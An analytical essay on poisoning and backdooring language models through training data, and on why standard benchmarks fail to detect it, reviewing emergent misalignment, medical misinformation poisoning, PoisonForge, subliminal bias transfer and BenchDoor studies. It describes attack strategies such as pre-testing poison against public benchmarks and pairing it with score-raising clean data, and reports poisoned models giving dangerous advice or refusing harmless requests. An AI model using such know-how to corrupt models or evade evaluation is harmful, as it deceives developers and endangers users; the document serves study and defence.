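In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call such behaviour misaligned because it conflicts with what the developers intended, and they call the spread from a narrow task to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure answers to the same requests did not develop it.

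An attacker who wants a coding assistant to write insecure code might plant similar examples, and would not want them to affect its other behavior. The loss argument explains why they can still affect it. All the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code, so ε was 1 and the clean term disappeared from the loss. A model could fit the examples by writing insecure code while remaining otherwise harmless, or by becoming harmful in general.

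Later work suggests why training sometimes produces the general change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions, as expected if both rely on the same internal features. Misalignment varied across questions, and the models' activity before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would become most misaligned.

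The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions. Only two of the 12, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with insecure code on both seeds. Three others did so on one seed. They also note that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

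Some findings about whether the change lasts may reflect quirks in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### What decides how far the damage spreads

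Clean examples in the same training set seem to help a great deal in keeping the damage local. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to answer in a template that resembled code, the rate rose to 25.0%. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code still had a rate of 22.3% with the template. The conversations limited the misbehaviour to inputs that looked like the bad examples, which is roughly what we would expect from the loss argument.

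Damage can spread beyond the subject of the poisoned data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. None of the recipes concerned money or business, so the damage had spread to other subjects but still depended on a connection to the sea. Poison usually reaches a model mixed with much more clean data, so this conditional damage is more relevant to deployed models than the damage in the original experiment.

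Larger models appear more susceptible. Across 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of misalignment after training on insecure code. They saw misalignment consistently only in models with more than about 200 billion parameters. The correlation depends heavily on those few large models, and the size of GPT-4o is a third-party estimate.

The length and speed of training also affect how far the damage spreads. Schreiber and Goldstein tested saved checkpoints and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, they had learned 93% of the task on average. OpenAI does not release checkpoints for GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept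 97.7% of task performance. An attacker might therefore contain the damage by training for less time or at a lower learning rate, though someone who only contributes data cannot choose either.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, a checkpoint without a significant difference may still be somewhat misaligned, and under adversarial prompts the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model. Second, Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one measures learning by task performance and the other by training loss.

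Damage spreads more readily to subjects close to the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models did significantly worse on the alignment test, which includes questions about safety and harm. The decline began early in training, and they could not prevent it without losing more than a tenth of the models' task performance. The medical poisoning study also found harm on medical topics its attack had not targeted.

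### Which ordinary tests notice broad damage

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, can reveal broad damage. Dubiński and colleagues report 47.4% accuracy for Betley's misaligned models, clearly below the original model's. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication with GPT-4o, scores worsened by 19.5 points on TruthfulQA and by 13.4 on their own alignment test. Changes this large would stand out in most model comparisons. The table shows results on the same tests when the damage depends on a cue.

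| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to standard questions | TruthfulQA | Misaligned answers with cues from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | About 20% | Fell to 47.4% | More frequent in coding contexts |
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | No drop | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | About 0.1% | No meaningful drop | 0.41% |

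Low rates of misalignment are hard to detect even with the right cue. An evaluator who asks eight questions once each has about an 83% chance of seeing a misaligned answer if the rate is 20%, but about a 3% chance if the rate is 0.41%. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 models, also describes misalignment that was broad in content but low in rate. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, more than many routine evaluations would.

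No single test catches every case. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's open models trained on insecure code, 15 combinations of model and seed showed significant damage on TruthfulQA or the alignment test. TruthfulQA missed two of them, and the alignment test missed eight. But among the 12 models trained on medical advice, the alignment test detected damage in all of them and TruthfulQA in only seven.

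To attribute a drop in a score to bad data, the evaluator needs a reference model fine-tuned similarly on clean data. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each insecure-code model with a secure-code model because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. A buyer rarely has such a reference. Truthfulness scores have also shifted in some models with backdoors, so a drop on TruthfulQA is a reason to investigate further, but the evaluator can't tell from it whether the damage is broad or depends on a trigger.

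## What the questions ask and how the answers are scored

A benchmark can include questions about the poisoned subject and still miss the damage. Most medical benchmarks for language models are multiple-choice exams, so the model only has to pick one of the supplied answers. Patients and doctors read the model's free-text answers, which can contain false statements even if the model passes the exam.

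### One drug question in two forms

Suppose an attacker has poisoned a model with articles claiming that belurexin, an invented blood-pressure drug, is safe for people with severe kidney disease, when in fact it can kill them. An exam question asks which condition makes belurexin dangerous and offers four answers. The evaluator's program reads the probability the model assigns to each answer and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice.

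| Answer | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease (correct) | 70% | 40% |
| Asthma | 10% | 25% |
| Migraine | 10% | 20% |
| Hay fever | 10% | 15% |

Both models choose kidney disease and score 1. The poison has greatly weakened the poisoned model's preference for the right answer, but the score only records which answer ranked first. The poisoned model also can't choose the attacker's claim, because it isn't one of the options.

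A user who asks the same question gives the model no answer options. The poisoned model may still name kidney disease as a reason to avoid the drug in most of its replies, but in others it writes that kidney patients can safely take it. It may also make this false claim when the user asks about something else, such as the usual dose. On a multiple-choice exam question about the dose, it could pick the right number but couldn't add the false claim.

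The exam would be more likely to detect the poisoning if one of its wrong options happened to match the false claim. For example, the poisoned model might well choose the full dose if that were an option in a question about dosing a patient with kidney failure. But exam writers pick wrong answers that will tempt students, and they don't know what an attacker has planted.

### What changes without the options

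*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions with and without the answer options. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, and it fell most for the two models specialised for medicine. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone, which suggests those questions were in their training data. However, their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct.

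These were ordinary models, so the 31-point gap doesn't measure the effect of poisoning. Some of the gap probably comes from the grading, since a question may ask for the best of the listed answers and a sensible reply can differ from the official one. But the gap does show that an exam score is a poor guide to what a model will write when it has no listed answers to choose from.

Models with planted false facts provide more direct evidence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One version learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. An evaluator who only asked the model to criticise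 such passages would have missed the fault.

This inconsistency mostly affected claims that contradict basic knowledge. When the false fact was more plausible, the models usually failed to spot it in a passage and stuck to it when another model argued against it. A subtle falsehood about an obscure drug is closer to these plausible facts, so a multiple-choice question that offered the falsehood as an option would have a good chance of catching it.

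Researchers who know which fact they planted can easily test it with both a two-option question and an open-ended one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes both types of question for planted facts, including one fact about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Grading free text across a whole medical exam is much harder. According to *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), such grading relies on expert annotators, and using a second model as the judge only partly automates it, because safety-critical fields such as healthcare still need expert oversight.

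### Poisoning medical models from the start of training

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues compared free text with benchmark scores in models they had poisoned. They used The Pile, a public collection of training text that combines moderated sources, such as medical research papers, with web pages anyone could have written. They chose 20 medical concepts in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 concepts. Most were in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, a medical literature database, but a significant number were in ordinary web pages.

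In each field, the researchers attacked ten concepts and kept the other ten as controls. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 5,000 false articles about each attacked concept, averaging 600 tokens each. Then they trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens of text. One was a clean baseline. For the other six, they replaced 0.5% or 1.0% of all training tokens with false articles about one of the fields.

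Some accounts of the experiment get these details wrong. TechSpot describes the doses as shares of the text about a topic, which would make them much smaller. NYU Langone, the hospital where the lead researcher works, says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the paper's supplement describes only models that the team trained itself.

To measure harm, Alber and colleagues gave the models short openings, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and had them continue for at least 30 tokens. They varied the wording by replacing the concept's name with randomly chosen synonyms. Human reviewers then judged whether hundreds of the passages were harmful. The poisoned models wrote more harmful passages than the baseline did, both about the attacked concepts and about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

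The researchers also ran the models on standard benchmarks. Besides MedQA and the two medical subjects from MMLU, they used 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exams, and 500 from PubMedQA, in which the model answers yes, no or maybe to a question about a research abstract. They also used two general tests, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, the second of which has the model predict the last word of a passage. For the multiple-choice questions, they presented the options in every possible order and averaged the probability of each answer. This corrects for a model's tendency to favour, say, the first option, but they still took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, as in the belurexin example.

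The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean one on all five medical benchmarks, counting the two MMLU subjects separately. NYU Langone calls this result unexpected.

### Harm at one token in 100,000

In further experiments, the researchers used false articles about vaccines and lowered the dose. The lowest dose at which they found a significant increase in harm was 0.001% of training tokens (roughly one million tokens, or 2,000 articles), in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 105 billion tokens.

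Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content at this dose. This almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points. TechSpot reports that a little over 7% of answers were harmful, and a relative rise of 4.8% on a rate near 7% would be only about a third of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in a review of a few hundred passages.

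Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives its p-value as 0.038. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison, but the researchers were looking for the lowest dose with a significant effect, and each extra dose they tested made a false positive more likely. The exact threshold is therefore uncertain. Carew also points out that the study used only one training dataset, so the threshold may differ for others.

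Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on the larger models:

- They began every prompt with an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful responses.
- They searched more than 23 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each prompt and gave it to the model as context.
- They fine-tuned a model with a 0.1% dose on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of these significantly reduced the share of harmful passages. A separate program that checked the finished text against a database of medical relationships worked better.

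The three remedies may still work. The models had not been instruction-tuned, which is the further training that teaches a chatbot to follow requests. To such a model, an instruction to be careful is more text to continue. The supplement acknowledges that results may differ for instruction-tuned models. The search for abstracts also returned only nine different ones, so it was a small trial of that method. And a remedy can help without the difference being statistically significant. If it cut the harmful share from 7% to 4%, a comparison of 200 passages with 200 others would fail to detect the improvement more often than not.

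The lack of instruction tuning also limits how far the main result applies to chatbots. A patient normally asks a complete question, and the model that replies has had a great deal of further training. The experiment shows that poisoned pretraining data can change how a model continues medical text, but it doesn't show how much of that change would remain in a finished product.

### Whether the scores had room to fall

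The matching benchmark scores could mean that the poisoned models kept their medical knowledge, or that none of the models, including the clean one, had much medical knowledge to begin with. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, and a model that starts near this level can't fall far, which is called a floor effect.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

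a = k + (1 − k)/4

If poison turns a fraction f of the known answers into guesses, the model loses three-quarters of a mark, on average, for each of them. Its accuracy falls by ¾fk, and since k = (a − 0.25)/0.75, this is the same as

f(a − 0.25)

The drop in score is therefore proportional to how far above chance the model scored before poisoning. The table shows how MedQA scores would change if poisoning destroyed a fifth of what a model knows.

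| Accuracy before poisoning | Fall in accuracy | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 11.0 points | 1.1 points |

Under the formula's assumption that a model guesses once its knowledge is gone, one that starts at 27% could lose all its medical knowledge and fall by only two points. If it instead learned to choose a particular wrong answer every time, it could score below 25%, but only if the false claim matched one of the options. Even then, a model that had been guessing would lose an average of only a quarter of a mark per affected question.

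The abstract and supplement of the *Nature Medicine* paper give no individual benchmark scores, and the press reports say only that the models performed comparably. These sources therefore don't show whether the models scored any better than random guessing.

Judging by results from similar models, Alber's smaller models probably did little better than chance on a medical licensing exam. Bouaziz and colleagues' models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models both scored close to chance on MMLU. Alber's smaller models had more training text than Bouaziz's but far fewer parameters than Madaan's.

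A small model can still score well, however. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, Google's MedGemma 4B, a medical model, scored 78.1% with the options supplied. Alber's larger models had about as many parameters, so their size alone doesn't put their scores at the floor. Their training and the choice of test matter at least as much. PubMedQA, for example, supplies the research abstract with the question, so a model can often find the answer there without having learned any medicine. A steady score on PubMedQA is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its medical knowledge.

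The scores probably held steady partly because few of the exam questions concerned the attacked concepts. But the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about other medical subjects, so a broad medical exam should have shown at least some decline if exam performance had suffered along with their writing. The scores may have been too near their floor to fall much, or the damage may have affected writing an answer more than choosing one. Without the scores, the published comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

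The reason the benchmarks missed the damage matters a great deal for current medical models, many of which score far above chance. If the main reason were that the tested models scored close to chance, the same benchmarks might work much better on current ones. The reason makes no difference to someone choosing between the tested models, because the benchmarks would not have revealed the damage either way.

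### The same comparison with a stronger model

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of this because it used GPT-4o, which scores well on medical exams. The researchers fine-tuned the model on poisoned responses to summaries of 1,000 hospital patients' notes and tested it on about 200 others. In separate attacks, the poisoned responses advised against COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, or ordered unnecessary scans. For each attack, the researchers also fine-tuned a reference model on clean responses to the same notes.

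The attacks greatly changed the free-text advice. The model recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after clean fine-tuning but only 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. The dangerous drug combination appeared in 0.5% of the clean model's responses and 60.2% of the poisoned model's. Recommendations for MRI scans rose from 45.5% to 97.0%.

The changes in benchmark accuracy were much smaller. Each cell below gives the clean model's score, then the poisoned model's.

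| Attack | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise against vaccination | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Recommend dangerous drugs | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Order unnecessary scans | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Scores of 70% or 80% leave plenty of room to fall, so a floor effect can't explain these results. A capable model can evidently give dangerous advice to most patients and still do well on medical exams. The poisoning had changed the model's recommendations on whether a particular patient should have a vaccine and its justifications for them, but the exams didn't require either.

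Two of the nine differences between clean and poisoned models are too large to call negligible, though Yang and colleagues describe them all that way. The vaccine attack lowered the MedMCQA score by 3.7 points, and the drug attack lowered the PubMedQA score by 6.5. Both drops are more than three standard errors, which would be rare by chance even among nine comparisons.

The fall on PubMedQA may have little to do with poison. The three clean models, which differed only in their fine-tuning task, scored from 61.6% to 67.7%, so an ordinary change of training data can move this score by about six points. On MedMCQA the clean models were within 1.3 points of one another, so the 3.7-point fall is harder to attribute to such a change. Confirming whether poison caused either fall would take several runs of each kind. A buyer without the clean reference model would see only a score of 69.9%, and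 would have little reason to suspect that the model recommends vaccination to just one patient in five.

This study used far more poison than Alber and colleagues did. The models in the table learned only from poisoned responses, and in other experiments the attacks weakened as the researchers mixed in more clean ones. In the published peer reviews of *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, one reviewer calls the attack setting "somewhat artificial". The setting is realistic if a malicious supplier does all the fine-tuning, but much less so for an outsider who can slip only a few examples into someone else's data.

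### An earlier study that edited the facts directly

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by altering about 1% of a model's parameters to replace one stored association with another. They left the training data unchanged, so this is model editing rather than data poisoning, but an evaluator has to look for the same kind of fault. After one such edit, GPT-J, an openly available model, wrote in several contexts that nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, treats high blood sugar.

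Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false facts and concluded that the edits did not affect general performance. Their main evidence was unchanged perplexity, which is a weaker check than testing the model on a medical exam.

They also ran an experiment in which multiple-choice answers did change. They wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and used them to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0% of the questions. This figure includes every changed answer, so some changes may have been from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right. False medical facts can therefore strongly affect multiple-choice answers when someone has matched the facts to the questions, but an attacker has no reason to do that.

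## Poison tied to inputs the benchmark does not contain

Medical exams failed to reveal poisoned medical advice even though their questions were about medicine. An attacker can make poisoning even harder to detect by corrupting the model's behaviour on inputs that no benchmark contains. This is easy to plan because the most widely used benchmarks are public. The attacker can read the questions before choosing a target and run the whole test on a trial model before releasing any poisoned data.

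### An unchanged score as part of the attack

Suppose the company that supplies training examples for a newspaper's summariser wants the summariser to flatter Aldermoor Foods. The supplier expects the newspaper to measure ROUGE on a public collection of news articles, so it searches the collection for Aldermoor's name and finds nothing. It then trains a trial model on the poisoned examples and calculates the model's ROUGE score on the same collection. If the score has fallen, it changes the examples and tries again. When the newspaper runs the test, it repeats a measurement that the supplier has already made.

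An attacker who tests poison against the benchmark in advance releases only what passes. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues include a similar condition in their definition of a successful attack. Besides high attack success and low spillover, they require the poisoned model to do ordinary tasks about as well as one trained only on clean data.

Keeping the test questions secret stops an attacker from checking individual items, but it gives limited protection because the attacker only needs to know roughly what kinds of task the benchmark covers. If the benchmark covers only mathematics, for example, the attacker can tie the poison to requests for poems without seeing any of the questions.

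The attacker's trial run still gives only an estimate of how well the poison will work. Someone who contributes data usually can't choose the developer's model, the training method or the rest of the training set, and each of these can change the result.

### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

For *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 freely downloadable models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from one of three writing tasks: writing a poem from a title, writing a story from a list of facts, or expanding a short summary into a longer story. The main results come from the poem task, with 16 versions of the poison for each model. The researchers measured attack success on 500 new poem prompts and spillover on 500 prompts from 50 other tasks.

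They chose open-ended writing because an extra year or place name fits naturally into a poem or story. Automated filters and human reviewers would easily notice the same insertion in a multiple-choice answer or a mathematical solution. Many standard benchmarks also don't test open-ended writing. MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge are all multiple-choice, so a model that mentions 1997 in every poem can still get full marks on them.

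The average attack success rate on poems was 38.8%. The rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models in their most vulnerable configurations, and reached 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. The highest of 16 results overstates the typical risk, but an attacker who runs trials can pick the version that works best. Spillover to the untargeted tasks averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6%. Before fine-tuning, the models never produced the chosen words on those tasks.

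The corrupted behaviour could also be broader than the examples that caused it. One set of poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the models trained on it inserted an average of 39. An evaluator who found the poisoned examples and searched the models' poems for those seven years would miss most of the inserted years.

Attack success was lower on the other two writing tasks, at 22.0% for expanding summaries and 12.3% for stories based on facts. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how much freedom each task left the writer, and poems scored highest. Tasks with more freedom may be easier to poison, and they are also the least like exam questions. The pattern is loose, though, because a fourth task, writing dialogue, was rated lowest for freedom but had a higher attack success rate than the fact-based stories.

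The poisoned models' scores on the three benchmarks differed from the originals' by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The largest change was a 3.4-point rise for Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge, and scores rose in almost half of the 36 comparisons. The paper concludes that scores dropped by at most one point, but its results include a 2.4-point drop for Gemma-2-9B on HellaSwag. The researchers ran these benchmarks on only one version of the poison per model. They compared the results with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on clean data, so the changes also include the effect of the 1,000 ordinary examples.

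A further experiment with three of the models shows that the benchmark scores depend little on whether the poison worked. The main experiments used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Sun and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. In the table, attack success is an average over several versions of the poison, and the benchmark scores are for one of them.

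| Model | Fine-tuning | Attack success | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 41.1% | 71.9% | 77.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full | 9.0% | 72.6% | 80.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 47.9% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 2.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | LoRA | 40.3% | 72.1% | 79.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Full | 2.1% | 71.7% | 79.1% | 58.4% |

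The attack mostly failed with full fine-tuning, but no benchmark score differed by more than 2.6 points between the two fine-tuning methods. Sun and colleagues think full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading the changes over more parameters. They also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, which could partly explain the lower success rates. Those low rates show that clean models don't often mention the chosen words in poems anyway, since the rates would otherwise have stayed high.

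### Bias carried by text about something else

Someone who read the ten poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* could at least see which task they came from. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied poison whose target doesn't appear in the training data in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They had a deliberately biased model write creative texts and computer code, deleted everything that mentioned the group it was biased against, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Earlier researchers had found that a model can pick up traits from another model by training on unrelated text that model wrote, an effect they call subliminal learning. Slight regularities in wording, each too weak to notice in a single example, probably carry the traits.

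To measure the effect on free-text answers, Cho and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions that invited a stereotype, such as why some people stay poor all their lives. GPT-4o rated each answer for bias from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers rated 50 or more as biased.

| Stereotype | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 20.4% | 46.8% | 26.4 points |
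| Black people are athletic, not intelligent | 20.4% | 70.0% | 49.6 points |
| Poor people are lazy | 18.8% | 80.4% | 61.6 points |

Cho and colleagues tested general ability with ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and MBPP (a set of Python programming problems). None of these contains questions about religion, race or poverty. They report changes of between −0.12 and +0.05 percentage points across three models, and conclude that testing a model's capabilities would not detect the attack.

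Those changes look too small. A test would need more than 3,000 questions for one answer to move its score by only 0.03 points, and GSM8K has about 1,300. Averaging over several fine-tuned models could produce smaller steps, but Sun and colleagues' scores moved by a whole point on average after training on fewer examples. The paper may have labelled proportions as percentage points. If so, the Llama model lost 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 9 on GSM8K, and a routine comparison would have shown that something had changed, though not that the model had become biased. The benchmark scores also come from models trained for three passes through the data, while the free-text results come from models trained for six. The rise in bias is therefore much better established than the claim that capability benchmarks missed it.

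One public benchmark did register the damage. BBQ tests for social bias with questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as which of two people committed a crime, so the right answer is "unknown". Its bias score is equivalent to

100 × (stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype)/all questions

After fine-tuning on the creative texts, the score for Muslims rose by 46.3 points for Llama, 35.4 for Mistral-7B and 26.8 for OLMo-2-7B. These are the highest values from several checkpoints, so they somewhat overstate the usual effect. They also seem to come from only 82 questions, since all the published scores for Muslims are multiples of 1/82, but that is enough to establish changes of this size.

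Whether this poison lies outside the benchmark therefore depends on which benchmark the evaluator runs. Cho and colleagues took their stereotypes from BBQ, so BBQ covers them, but an attacker could pick a group or a company that BBQ leaves out. Even with BBQ, an evaluator who looked only at averages could miss the damage. At one checkpoint, Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points while its scores for seven other religious groups fell by an average of 3.0, so the average over all eight groups rose by only 1.3 points.

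Fine-tuning instead on the biased model's solutions to mathematics problems produced no meaningful increase in bias. Transfer was usually weaker when the biased model and the fine-tuned model came from different families. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, the score for Muslims rose by up to 23.2 points, but the scores for the other three groups rose by less than four.

### Poisoned data that raises the score

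An unchanged benchmark score removes a reason to reject a dataset but gives a developer no reason to use it. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker therefore also wants training on the poisoned data to improve the model's benchmark scores. The datasets teach models to reason step by step before answering. The attacker changes only some of the written reasoning and leaves the questions and correct final answers alone. In one example, poisoned reasoning about organic chemistry leads a model to recommend a particular product when users later ask about online privacy.

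The attack succeeded on more than 70% of targeted inputs, although the training data contained no examples of the targeted tasks. Scores improved by 10% to 15% on the reasoning benchmarks GPQA (difficult science questions), MATH-500 and AIME24 (both competition mathematics). A developer who used the data to improve a model's reasoning would see that improvement, but the model would also make the product recommendations.

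In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) set the same goal for backdoors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B on three tasks: MMLU, judging the sentiment of tweets (TweetEval), and answering harmless questions about sensitive subjects without refusing (FalseReject). The benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations (two models, three tasks and five attack scenarios), and attack success rates ranged from 82.3% to 100%.

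In 24 of the 30 configurations, however, the attacker also controlled the benchmark's test questions. In 18 of these, the developer trained on the test questions or on rewritten versions of them. In the other six, the attacker helped the model score well by planting a cue in both the training and the test questions. Some of the results would look suspicious to an experienced reader. Qwen2.5-3B scored 99% on MMLU in two scenarios, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *PoisonForge* scored 82%.

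The remaining six configurations are more relevant to an evaluator with a trustworthy benchmark, because the attacker supplied only training data.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.3% | 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 4B | 55.5% | 59.1% | 100% |
| TweetEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 56.5% | 73.8% | 99.7% |
| TweetEval | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 72.6% | 100% |
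| FalseReject | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| FalseReject | Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% | 86.6% | 99.7% |

On MMLU, the trigger was a small change in how the answer options were labelled, and it made the models choose the first option. Only this difference in labelling kept the trigger out of the benchmark. Correct answers were spread evenly across the positions, so an evaluator who happened to use the trigger's labels would have seen accuracy drop to between 25% and 28%.

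On FalseReject, the corrupted models refused harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. Wu and colleagues tested the models on FalseReject questions about other subjects, so these refusals couldn't lower the score. In the scenarios where the attacker poisoned the test set, that set did include questions about self-harm and drug use, and the gains were 17 to 22 points instead of 36 or 37. Wu and colleagues suggest that the refusals may explain part of this difference.

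### Where the gain comes from

The poison itself doesn't raise the score on an honest benchmark. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of poison in Qwen's training data, the gain shrank on all three tasks. The gain comes from the clean examples supplied with the poison, and it can be split into two parts:

observed gain = (clean-trained score − original score) − (clean-trained score − poison-trained score)

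The first bracket is what the clean data would have added, and the second is the damage the poison does. The developer can measure only the difference between them, because separating them would require a clean version of the dataset.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two models to sort computer-security alerts into malicious and harmless. In the poisoned data, malicious alerts from a user called Alice were labeled "benign". Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.0% without fine-tuning, 96% after clean fine-tuning and 82.7% after poisoned fine-tuning. Poisoning lowered the score by 13.3 points, but a security team would still have seen a gain of 64.7 points over the original model. The poisoned model missed all of Alice's malicious alerts, while the clean one missed 20%.

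These numbers may mean that the poisoned models called every alert harmless, which is a cruder fault than the one Karlsen and Eilertsen describe. Their other model, Qwen3-4B, scored 17.3% before fine-tuning and never called one of Alice's alerts harmless. After poisoning, both models scored 82.7%, which is 100% minus 17.3%. That is what we would expect if the untuned Qwen model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert harmless. About 85% of the alerts in the main dataset were harmless, so a model could get a respectable score this way without detecting any attacks. Karlsen and Eilertsen report only overall accuracy for the ordinary alerts, which can't rule this out. Scoring other users' malicious alerts separately would have shown whether this happened.

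### Why a higher score helps poison spread

Suppose a developer tries three training datasets and keeps the one that raises the benchmark score most. Two are clean and raise it by 3 and 4 points. The third comes from an attacker who has collected better examples, which raise the score by 6 points, and added poison, which lowers it by 1. The developer chooses the poisoned dataset because its net gain of 5 points is the largest.

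Developers adopt outside data on a large scale. Chaudhari and colleagues list six popular reasoning datasets with between 2,000 and 76,000 downloads a month. A single example can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, so checking a whole dataset by hand would take a lot of work. If the developer then publishes the improved model, other people may use it too because of its higher score.

Nobody has measured how often this happens. Wu and colleagues use the score gain to represent developers' incentive to adopt a dataset, but they acknowledge that developers also consider the supplier's reputation, the cost and their own organisation's rules. A gain over an untuned model may also not persuade developers if clean alternatives offer a larger one.

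*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrite themselves after evaluating their own performance, so no person has to make the choice. The researchers gave such agents poisoned benchmarks and checked whether later versions wrote vulnerable code on neutral tasks. Some attacks worked and others failed, depending on the vulnerability, the benchmark and the model.

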